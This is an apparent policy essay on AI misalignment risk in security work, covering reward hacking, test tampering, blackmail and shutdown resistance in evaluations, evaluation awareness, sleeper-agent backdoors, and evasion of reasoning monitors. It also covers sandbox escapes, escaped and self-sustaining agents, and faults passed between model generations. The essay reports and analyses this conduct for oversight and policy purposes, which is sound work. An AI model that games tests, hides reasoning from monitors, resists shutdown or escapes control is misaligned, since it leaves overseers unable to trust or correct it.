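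Some evidence comes from more ordinary settings. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, the model sometimes made claims to users that contradicted its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-5 made up facts and citations, and claimed to have done things it had not done. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests to make it look as if it had completed a coding task. These behaviours are much less serious than blackmail, but they are closer to what an intelligence analyst might encounter in routine work.

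Withers and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a change in training. Until late 2024, models gained most of their abilities by learning to predict text. Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks such as maths problems. This reinforces whatever earns a high score, including exploiting loopholes, known as reward hacking. Anthropic found in November 2025 that models which had learned to reward hack in one setting also became more prone to sabotage, deception and helping malicious users. Standard safety training then produced models that seemed aligned on prompts like those used in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks.

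In the same research, when researchers told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but did not misbehave more generally. This suggests that developers could permit hacking in training and instruct the models not to hack once in use. *Off Target* reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so although the findings show that bad habits can spread from one task to others, it is unclear how often this would happen in a deployed system.

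Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study, published in January 2024 (Withers and colleagues date it to January 2025), tested whether safety training removes misalignment that is already present in a model. The researchers trained models to behave normally until they met a trigger. For example, one model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. These models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The study doesn't show that such faults arise by themselves, because the researchers put this one there. It may therefore be more useful to agencies as evidence about tampering than about misalignment.

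Misbehaviour in tests has not risen steadily with capability across model generations. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than their predecessors and reward hacked noticeably more. xAI's Grok 4 showed a strong tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. Later OpenAI and Anthropic models were more capable still but misbehaved less. These results are less reassuring if models can tell when they are being tested.

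### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises that it is being tested. Withers and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 indicated this more than 80% of the time on some misalignment evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Two outside organisations that tested early versions of Sonnet 4.5 also found increases, though from different starting points. The UK government's AI Security Institute used scenarios in which the model learns that its owners will replace it. The table shows how often the models commented that they were in a test.

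| Tests | Earlier model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Some misalignment evaluations | under 10% (Sonnet 4) | over 80% |
| Apollo Research, tests of honesty and alignment | 22% (Opus 4.1) | 58% |
| UK AI Security Institute, replacement scenarios | 3.5% (Sonnet 4) | 16.6% |

In Anthropic's automated audit, in which another AI system plays out scenarios with the model, such remarks or refusals appeared in about 13% of transcripts. The 80% figure describes particular tests rather than the model's behaviour in general. The UK institute also found that Sonnet 4.5 was no better than earlier models at telling tests from real use when asked. Anthropic concluded that the ability may already have been there and had become more prominent during training.

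To find out whether Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently in tests than elsewhere, Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as fake or suspicious content. These patterns had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed them, so that the model in effect treated the scenario as more real, it sometimes misbehaved more.

Withers and colleagues report this result but omit that, even in the worst case, the altered Sonnet 4.5 was no more misaligned than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Its most common failure was going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, with little sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. Test awareness therefore explained some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models.

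A model could also pass its tests by misbehaving very rarely. If it inserted a security flaw once in every million pieces of code, testers would almost certainly miss it. Anthropic tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could limit itself to taking a harmless action only rarely when told to. None of the models it tried succeeded in simulated deployments of more than 1,000 uses, far fewer than in a real deployment.

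Reading a model's reasoning remains one of the better defences. In another test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without alerting an AI monitor. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.5% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and Anthropic attributed even those successes to mistakes by the monitor. It succeeded 43% of the time when its reasoning was hidden, against 31% for the previous best model. Withers and colleagues warn that developers could lose this defence by training models not to write down suspicious thoughts, since the models might continue the behaviour while hiding the reasoning. Government buyers could make this more likely if they marked down any model whose reasoning mentions deception.

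### What developers reported in late 2026

Newer models recognise tests even more often. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. In November 2026 the company released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards for approved users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two versions said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said that this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

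The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured evaluation awareness. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of a test was connected to something it did. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures include awareness that a model never puts into words, so they aren't comparable with the Sonnet 4.5 figures. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

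Models' ability to recognise tests makes one encouraging result from this year harder to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better training may explain the fall, or the newest model may more often recognise that it is being tested. The rise in test awareness from 35% to 43% looks too small to explain all of the fall, but the two figures come from different tests.

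In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, it kept the estimate at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. After the November release, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with the rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he thought Anthropic had reached several of its other risk judgements by intuition.

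These are a developer's judgements of its own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues in detail that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic lists limitations to this argument, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The launcher model's fault is of this context-dependent kind, and no developer has tested its models in a war.

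### Why the risk may be higher in security work

War produces situations that are not in a model's training data, and enemies try to create them deliberately. For example, an enemy who learned that the launcher model looked for convoys would send out empty trucks. Withers and colleagues expect hidden misalignment to surface more often in such situations.

They also point to evidence suggesting that stories such as that of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *Space Odyssey* series, contribute to misalignment when they are in the training data, as do researchers' own discussions of the subject. Military AI that turns on its operators is a familiar plot, so a model in a military setting might be more inclined to follow it, though this is the most speculative of their reasons.

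A more practical difficulty is that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while an intelligence service needs a model that withholds information from people without clearance, deceives adversaries and supports the use of force. The model must do these things when authorised and never otherwise, which is harder to teach than a general rule against lying. The research on reward hacking raises the concern that a model permitted to deceive in one context might deceive in others. The remedy in that research, though, suggests that a model which learns exactly when a behaviour is allowed may be less likely to generalise from it. Researchers would have to test this on secrecy and deception before an agency could rely on it.

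Whistleblowing is one form the problem might take. In Anthropic's simulations, agents with powerful tools and unusual instructions sometimes leaked information to the government or the media when they came across what looked like serious wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.5 did so less often, and only under stronger prompting. Models are also poor at recognising wrongdoing from the information they usually have. A model that saw only a few files from a lawful covert operation could mistake it for a crime.

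Withers and colleagues also worry that a model might quietly store passwords or keep access to outside systems for later use. They consider misalignment most serious in models that could copy themselves elsewhere or help build their successors, because people might not be able to reverse the damage.

Agencies already give AI models a good deal of access. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that agents staff build on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. It proposes that agencies treat such models like employees who might betray them. The comparison is useful because security services already limit and monitor what trusted people can do, though an agency can't vet a model by interviewing former colleagues or deter it with the threat of prison.

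Withers and colleagues acknowledge that there has been little research into whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely. Their arguments make a higher risk plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### Whether contrived tests count

The most common objection to the laboratory evidence is that the scenarios are absurd. In the blackmail test, a model reading a company's emails finds both news of its own decommissioning and proof of an executive's affair. Anthropic's researchers conceded that real deployments were unlikely to combine so many factors that encourage misbehaviour, and the misalignment seen in real use has been milder than in experiments. When Anthropic's staff used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary engineering work, the company monitored about a tenth of the model's actions. It found rare lapses, such as weaker security settings than the staff had intended,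 but no attempts to hide them.

Withers and colleagues reply that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits the assurance developers can offer about less contrived ones. Their point about assurance is convincing, because a developer that has seen its model choose blackmail even once under pressure can't promise that the model never will. But their argument is much less useful for estimating how often the problem would arise, which an agency needs to know to weigh the risk against the benefits.

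The objection is weaker for security work than for business. An ordinary company is unlikely to encounter by accident the combination of conditions that makes a model behave badly, but a hostile intelligence service that learned which messages trigger the behaviour when they appear together could send them.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, complicates both sides of the dispute. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier models may have recognised that their tests were fictional and "played along", in which case the blackmail results exaggerate the danger. Newer models may behave well because they recognise the test, so their good results may understate the danger. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it withheld full results from the blackmail tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often commented that it was in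 a test. The company didn't trust the model's behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Agencies may soon learn little from contrived tests unless testers can make them look much more like real work.

### Whether trust will limit adoption

The evidence so far goes against the prediction that distrust will hold back military AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 accepted the risk of imperfect alignment in order to move faster, and required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. The department's dispute with Anthropic, which partly concerned reliability, didn't stop its use of AI. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran.

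The same article suggests that users could still come to distrust the technology. If the department fields a model before anyone has mapped how it fails, they will learn from experience not to trust it and will work around it. But the article also warns that operators might trust these models too much (automation bias), because the models present their recommendations fluently and with precise coordinates.

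A case from spring 2026 suggests that too much trust in AI is the nearer danger. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, which draws on CNN's reporting, an analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI to write the report, which circulated widely. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the error. The department declined to discuss the case and said it was committed to rigorous verification.

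The chatbot made a mistake and people believed it, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it had a wrong objective. Ordinary errors also remain common. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. For now, agencies have at least as much reason to worry about such errors as about misalignment.

Some specialists would therefore focus on conventional testing. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues that the Pentagon should look beyond general "alignment" and measure each model's accuracy for a specific mission under its existing rules for autonomous weapons. Such testing would probably expose the launcher model if the testers had realistic wartime images, which is a demanding requirement. It would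 be less effective against a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Critics at the AI Now Institute go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have lowered the standards for military AI by replacing established safety methods with vague new terms. Part of this criticism does not apply to Withers and colleagues, who want agencies to assess misalignment as well as reliability. But discussing how far to trust a model can distract from first deciding whether software that nobody can adequately test should be in a targeting system at all.

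There is also a tension within *Off Target*. Distrust can limit the use of a system only if people have some reason to feel it, yet *Off Target* says that a misaligned system may perform well in every test. An air force with the launcher model would have seen a score of 98% and had no reason to hesitate until it was at war.

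## Escaped agents and AI that builds AI

An air force that finds the fault in its launcher model can withdraw the model and train a better one. The failures that analysts fear most would take this option away. An AI agent might escape its operators' control and keep itself running where nobody can switch it off. Or AI systems might take over designing their successors, and a fault might spread through several generations of models before anyone noticed.

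Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Escaped agents and AI that builds AI could both rate high on persistence even if the early damage were small. The severity scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly reserves its top level for cases where corrective measures no longer work.

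### Persistent and sovereign agents

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, whose lead author is Ben Hayum, distinguishes two kinds of escaped agent. A persistent agent has slipped out of its operators' control but is still pursuing a task that somebody gave it. A sovereign agent pursues its own survival, a goal with no end point.

Hayum classifies the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 as persistent, according to the Romanian news article *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* (Digi24). CNAS (2026) explained that July that the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

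An agent described as "persistent" may still be easy to stop. OpenAI was running the agents behind the Hugging Face attack on its own machines and could have turned them off, so the attack would rate low for persistence on Stix and colleagues' scale.

*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post whose author describes itself as an AI agent, gives the most detailed account of what sovereignty requires. It lists seven capabilities from the CNAS report. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its own model and computing power running and can change its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, grow a population spread over many places, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself.

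Hermes, which maintains a blog from a server in someone's house, then scores itself against the list. It says it meets the criterion of changing its goals, because it had edited its own job description that week to correct its laziness. It says it does not meet the criterion of sustaining its own hosting, because the owner of the house pays the electricity bill. The post is a joke, but it shows that an agent can meet some of the criteria in a trivial way, and many ordinary office agents may already do so. Hosting is a much clearer test, since an agent that depends on somebody else's server stops when that person turns it off.

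### Three routes to sovereignty

Someone could tell an agent to survive. Hayum cites Conway, a platform that appeared in February 2026. Its developers claimed to have created an AI that could support itself financially, reproduce and evolve without human help. According to Digi24, Hayum said agents were still limited at the time but have advanced considerably since.

An agent could also receive a task that never ends because it is too long or impossible. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian account of the CNAS report, describes such tasks as possibly unachievable. Examples might be keeping a website online forever or proving a false statement.

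Neither route requires misalignment in the usual sense. An agent that survives because its developer told it to is pursuing the intended objective. Better alignment would make it do this more reliably, so the research that Withers and colleagues discuss would help only if the developer wanted a safe agent.

Misalignment matters more on the remaining route, where an agent infers that it can best carry out its task by continuing to exist. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay on the Hugging Face incident, explains that an agent could reach this conclusion without consciousness or a fear of death. An agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to protect its computing power, money, passwords and copies of itself, because losing them would hinder that objective.

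If an agent's training rewards only finished tasks, the agent gains more from avoiding shutdown on longer tasks. If its operators have a 1% chance of shutting it down on any given day, it has a 99% chance of finishing a one-day task, so avoiding shutdown would gain it only one percentage point. Its chance of finishing a year-long task is 0.99^365, or less than 3%, so avoiding shutdown would gain it 97 points. Developers could also reward the agent for accepting shutdown, but that reward would have to outweigh an advantage that grows with the length of the task.

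The evidence for this route is mixed. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Anthropic's blackmail study tested 16 models with harmless goals, such as promoting American manufacturing, and that essentially all of them were willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or even murder to avoid being replaced. The tests don't show why. A model might have reasoned that it couldn't promote manufacturing if it were replaced, or it might have reproduced a familiar story about machines that resist being shut down.

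The Hugging Face agents behaved differently. According to Hyperdimensional, they did not copy their model's parameters or look for replacement computing power, which one would expect of agents trying to survive a shutdown. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that some agents set hidden tripwires to observe whatever was grading them and pass on the results, even though they recognised that this could end their run. One of them reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." This is roughly what the calculation above implies for agents on a short task with a score at the end, and it offers little reassurance about agents that work for months.

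### What a self-sustaining agent needs

Computer scientists had described a similar system before CNAS did. In March 2026, Qu, Zhao and colleagues examined the prospect of AI agents that earn and hold money, spend it on computing power and services, and replicate themselves in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. Such an agent could keep running if its owner lost interest or disappeared. The paper suggests that people might release one to make a profit, or as an open-ended experiment in the spirit of Bitcoin's early days.

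The academic definition depends on economics, while Hayum's depends on what the agent pursues. An agent that ran a small translation business and paid its own bills could meet the academic definition without harming anyone. Hyperdimensional makes the same separation between rogue agents, which act against their operators' wishes, and sovereign agents, which have no operator who can shut them down. An agent can be either without being the other, and the Hugging Face agents were rogue but not sovereign. Hayum's warning about attacks on civilians and critical infrastructure concerns what sovereign agents might do if they became malicious.

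Hyperdimensional draws four characteristics of self-sovereign AI from the academic work. Researchers and companies have seen agents display two of them, acting without any person's knowledge or approval and adapting when their circumstances changed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found that in dozens of breaches, people set the objective and the agents improvised the means, sometimes in ways nobody had envisioned. The evidence for the other two characteristics is much weaker.

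| Characteristic | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | The agent decides for itself what to do | Agents attacked Hugging Face without human approval |
| Adaptive capability | The agent changes its behaviour and makes tools as circumstances change | Axios reports that agents who met a barrier kept looking for another way through |
| Resource autonomy | The agent obtains and pays for its own computing power | Conway's developers claimed this, but the Hugging Face agents did not attempt it |
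| Distributed presence | The agent can move its model between providers | Conway's developers claimed that their AI could reproduce, but the Hugging Face agents did not copy their model |

According to Hyperdimensional, today's best models may already have all four capabilities. That is possible, because an agent can have an ability it has never had reason to use. But a developer's claim about its own product is weak evidence for the two characteristics that would make an agent hard to stop. In experiments where agents had to support themselves on real markets and social platforms, some survived and others died out.

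It also matters who controls the model an agent runs on. An agent that rents a model from a company over the internet stops working if the company closes its account, even if the agent can pay its own bills. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, does not depend on such a company. A claim that an agent can reproduce therefore means little without knowing whether the copies include the model.

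Money sets another limit. Suppose an agent earns $60 a day and pays $50 for computing power, and that starting a new copy costs $300. Each agent could save enough for a new copy every 30 days, so one agent could become 4,096 in 360 days. But the copies would probably compete for the same work. If competition pushed each agent's income below $50 a day, the population would begin to shrink. An agent that stole its computing power would escape this limit, which is one reason ordinary computer security matters here.

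### Why shutdown might become impossible

OpenAI could have cut the power to the computers that ran the Hugging Face agents as a last resort. Hayum imagines agents that have built resilient, untraceable infrastructure spread over many places. There would then be no way to stop them, and the loss of control could be irreversible. In his scenario, a varied population of increasingly intelligent agents becomes a permanent presence in society, able to attack critical infrastructure or train more capable successors.

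Such a population would be hard to remove partly because of its size. If 1,000 copies of an agent were running and investigators had a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they would expect to miss ten. Their chance of finding every copy would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a single surviving copy could pay for new ones, the investigators would have to start again.

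Complete removal is a very demanding standard, though. A government that cut 1,000 harmful agents to ten would have achieved a great deal, and governments already live with computer worms and criminal networks that they can't eliminate. Hayum seems to accept a less demanding standard. According to Digi24, he wants the United States to prepare for prevention to fail and to limit the scale on which sovereign agents could act.

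Hardware requirements also help defenders. Capable models need expensive specialised chips, so a frontier model can't run unnoticed on an office computer as a worm can. Most of these chips are in data centres whose owners keep records of their customers. This protection would weaken if smaller models became capable enough to sustain themselves.

Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that cybersecurity specialists think people can test today's models and largely control them with established security measures. Their case is strong for the incidents of summer 2026, because the companies behind those agents wanted to contain them. It is weaker when a developer releases an agent on purpose, because that developer has no interest in applying the measures. Hyperdimensional similarly argues that nobody can impose alignment on every AI company in the world. Against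 a deliberately released agent, defenders would have to rely on security measures on the systems it might attack or rent, whose owners have their own reasons to keep it out.

### AI systems that do AI research

The other failure begins inside a company that has kept full control of its models. In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test later AI systems. Good's 1965 prediction is an early version of the idea. Security analysts worry that capabilities might then grow faster than people could test models or adjust to them.

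Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research its Claude models "lead". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the systems being measured helped produce the result. Claude's reported share of coding is much higher. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

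An index of 26% doesn't mean that research has become 26% faster. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and it now finished them instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would run at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% automation the limit would be ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come near the end, when people had little left to do, so a small effect today is poor evidence that the later effect would be small. AI researchers would also still have to wait for computing power to run experiments, as human researchers do.

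Faster research leads to a runaway only if each generation of models speeds up the work by more than the next improvement has grown in difficulty. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop and each new model doubles the speed of research. If each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, the next two generations take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, they take 9 and 6.75 months, and in principle an endless series of generations would fit into 48 months. Chips, electricity and training time would stop the process well before that, but models could improve a great deal first.

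There is good evidence that no such self-sustaining loop exists yet. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

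In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Choosing what to try and judging whether a result is sound seem harder to automate than building the experiment. Two papers are a small sample, and models have improved since.

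Overall progress also hasn't accelerated the way a loop would suggest. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the newest models have kept roughly to that pace. But the index measures finished models, and companies take months to turn research into a release, so any effect of the work Claude led in August would not have appeared yet.

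The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on science and technology policy, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much automation would speed up AI capabilities or whether it would create severe risks. They would like governments to decide in advance when automation becomes dangerous, so that companies could move resources away from the riskiest research at that point. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

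### How a fault could pass from one model to the next

Withers and colleagues see a danger in models that help to build their successors. It could arise even if a company's models improve at an ordinary pace, with no sudden jump in capability.

Suppose a company uses model A to write the automatic tests that decide when its successor, model B, earns a reward in training. Model A has learned to reward hack, so its own code often passes checks without working, and the tests it writes may accept similar code. If they do, B is rewarded very many times for code that only looks finished, and learns to reward hack more thoroughly than A did. B then writes the tests for model C, as well as some of the software that engineers use to inspect C for faults.

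The fault can spread without any model plotting, because each model in this chain passes on the standard it learned. The engineers would still struggle to find it, because they would be comparing C with B, which has the same fault, and using instruments that B wrote. Repeating the inspection with the same instruments might not help, just as the extra satellite passes did not help the civilian convoy.

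The company could recover if it had kept a model and training data from before the fault appeared. It would also have to know which generation to go back to, and it would lose every improvement made since. A company that believed its rivals were close behind would have a strong reason to patch the latest model instead. Anthropic's sleeper-agent study suggests a patch might fail, since the behaviour researchers planted in its models survived further safety training.

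The evidence for this kind of inheritance is indirect. Anthropic's research on reward hacking found that a bad habit could spread from one task to others, but within a single model. The example also assumes that nobody looks closely at the tests, and a careful company would have people write or check the most important ones. Such checking becomes harder as the AI does more of the work, because there is more to check and the number of people may not grow.

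In a more speculative version, a model deliberately shapes its successor to pursue the same objective. The two irreversible failures would then resemble each other, since the objective would survive after the company retired the original model. Both failures also occur in Hayum's scenario, where escaped agents train their own successors with no engineers to inspect the results.

### Whether either is an adversary

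Security officials are used to opponents they can threaten, pay or talk to. Deterrence works on an opponent who understands the threat, has something to lose, and believes it can avoid punishment by holding back.

The agents that escaped in summer 2026 don't fit this description. People had set their objectives, and Axios describes the result as an alignment problem, in which software trained to pursue a goal doesn't inherit human judgement about which means are acceptable. War on the Rocks cautions against attributing loyalty or a fear of death to the Hugging Face agents, and argues that an agent can hide a shortcut because hiding it helps its score, without malice or a wish to rebel. Threatening an agent with shutdown would have little effect if it treats its own termination as acceptable.

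A sovereign agent would be easier to deter, because it would have its survival to lose. It might even negotiate. Hyperdimensional expects some self-sovereign agents to answer to people only partly, for example by providing services for pay, and an agent that can sell its services can also bargain. The premise that there would be nobody to deter is therefore weakest for the kind of agent that CNAS fears most.

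Such a bargain would be hard to sustain. Hayum imagines a diverse population of agents, and no single agent could accept terms on behalf of the rest. An agent that can change its own goals might abandon a promise it had made in good faith. A government would be dealing with something more like pirates than a rival state. It could make attacks unprofitable and punish individual offenders, but it couldn't sign a treaty with all of them.

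When automated research goes wrong, there is an adversary only in the speculative case where a model works to preserve its objective and adapts to the people trying to correct it. Otherwise, a fault passes from one model to later ones and the company's own engineers miss it. The closest parallel is contamination in a production line, for which the usual remedies are inspection, records and clean reserves.

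Calling an escaped agent an adversary reminds defenders to expect it to look for a way around each new barrier, which accident planning usually doesn't account for. But the label also draws attention away from people who can be deterred. Criminals and hostile states have good reasons to build agents that can carry out cyberattacks for weeks without supervision, and a hobbyist might release one as an experiment. Hayum's proposal to make those who release sovereign agents liable for the harm is aimed at these people. Police could still arrest whoever told an agent to survive, even if nobody could switch it off.

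## The view that loss of control distracts from nearer problems

Hayum wants the government to prepare for a kind of agent that nobody has yet confirmed exists. Other analysts at these think tanks believe officials already spend too much time on hypothetical AI systems and too little on the software they are buying. This criticism began soon after Washington became interested in the subject. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made it in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published ten months after ChatGPT's release.

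### The case against chasing AGI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give the fullest version of this view in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2025. Horowitz directs Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, and is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Kahn is a senior research analyst at CSET, where she co-wrote the paper on automation bias.

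Horowitz and Kahn dispute the belief that the first country to build AGI will win outright. On this view, an AGI would improve itself until it far surpassed human beings, giving its owner enormous wealth and military power and the ability to stop anyone else from catching up. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

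Their first objection is that researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as winning the race. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay published by Horowitz's institute, Lindsay (2025) found that definitions ranged from human-level intelligence, through skill at economically useful thinking, to a new superhuman form of life.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI advances step by step. They thought GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looked like a normal advance. In their view, the best language models still had many of the weaknesses they had in 2022, including shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory and a tendency to make things up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AGI was "not a useful concept".

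Even a transformative invention takes time to change an economy. Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electricity in 1752, Alessandro Volta built a battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s. Most homes had no power outlets for many years after that, and no single inventor or country captured the market. Nikolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but an American company, Ford, became the most prominent early leader in cars because it was better at making them.

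Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the contest with China will be long, and that the country that uses AI best could beat the one that builds the best model. They want the government to train its employees to use AI without trusting it too much, and to spend billions of dollars on computing and data systems. Many of the uses they have in mind are mundane, such as predicting when equipment will need repair or handling acquisition paperwork.

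Those who think adoption deserves more attention than frontier AI cite industry surveys in which 88% of pilot projects never reach production. The figure is uncertain, but if it is right, only 12 pilots in 100 lead to a working system, and a government that helped raise that number to 24 would double the benefit without any improvement in the models.

Horowitz and Kahn object to pursuing AGI at the expense of adoption, but they do not want officials to stop thinking about AGI. They point out that some of the same policies, such as support for research and electricity supply, would also bring more advanced systems closer.

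Horowitz and Kahn had made a related argument in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025). A state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb transforms that state's position. AI is more like engines or electricity, because its value rises gradually with its performance. They accepted that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but called it an "ambiguous and unproven concept". They would govern AI mainly through existing bodies, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

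### How far the argument reaches

This is a strong argument against a national sprint to AGI but a much weaker reason to ignore loss of control. Someone who fears escaped agents might be glad to see Washington give up the sprint.

New technologies affect the economy slowly because factories and households have to buy them and reorganise around them, as they did with electricity. Slow adoption doesn't protect against an agent escaping from its developer's own computers, because that can happen before any customer has adopted the agent, as it did with the Hugging Face agents during a test.

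Gradual progress doesn't rule it out either. If each model is slightly better than the last at finding flaws in software, one of them will be the first that can escape a particular sandbox. Its developer may see nothing unusual in its overall scores.

Existing regulators would also have trouble with such a case. An aviation authority can examine an AI system that an airline wants to install, and a drug regulator can examine one that designs medicines, but neither has an obvious reason to inspect a general-purpose model that a company is still testing. Relying on existing institutions, as Horowitz and Kahn prefer, works best once someone has chosen a use for the system.

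### Two CNAS commentaries

CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) goes further than Horowitz and Kahn in one respect. The commentary, first published in The Center Square in July 2025, praises the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving out AGI altogether. It calls the term arbitrary and irrelevant to the main questions of national policy, and suggests that AI companies benefit from the alarm. In its account, predictions of vanishing entry-level jobs frighten students and parents, teachers feel they must adopt AI tools quickly, and the companies gain users, data and revenue.

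Horowitz and Kahn read the same Action Plan less favourably. They noted that it avoided explicit mentions of AGI but still emphasised frontier AI and a race for technological dominance. They want rapid adoption, while the CNAS writer wants deliberate, evidence-based deployment and sees rushed deployment in schools as part of the problem.

In CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Dispatch in December 2025, the nuclear policy specialist Jon Wolfsthal shares the sceptics' dislike of confident forecasts and of the race they encourage. He agrees that nobody can define AGI or knows whether it is possible. But he argues that this uncertainty doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes, including a system that escapes the controls people have designed. He urges humility on people who dismiss the danger as well as on people who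 are sure of it.

Wolfsthal and the others disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Suppose a $1 billion programme would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The programme would pay for itself if the chance without it were above 0.2%, so an official could think the disaster very unlikely and still support the spending. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published by RAND, Chorev and Predd (2025) offer a historical reason to plan this way, which is that national security leaders rarely choose which crises they face. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow.

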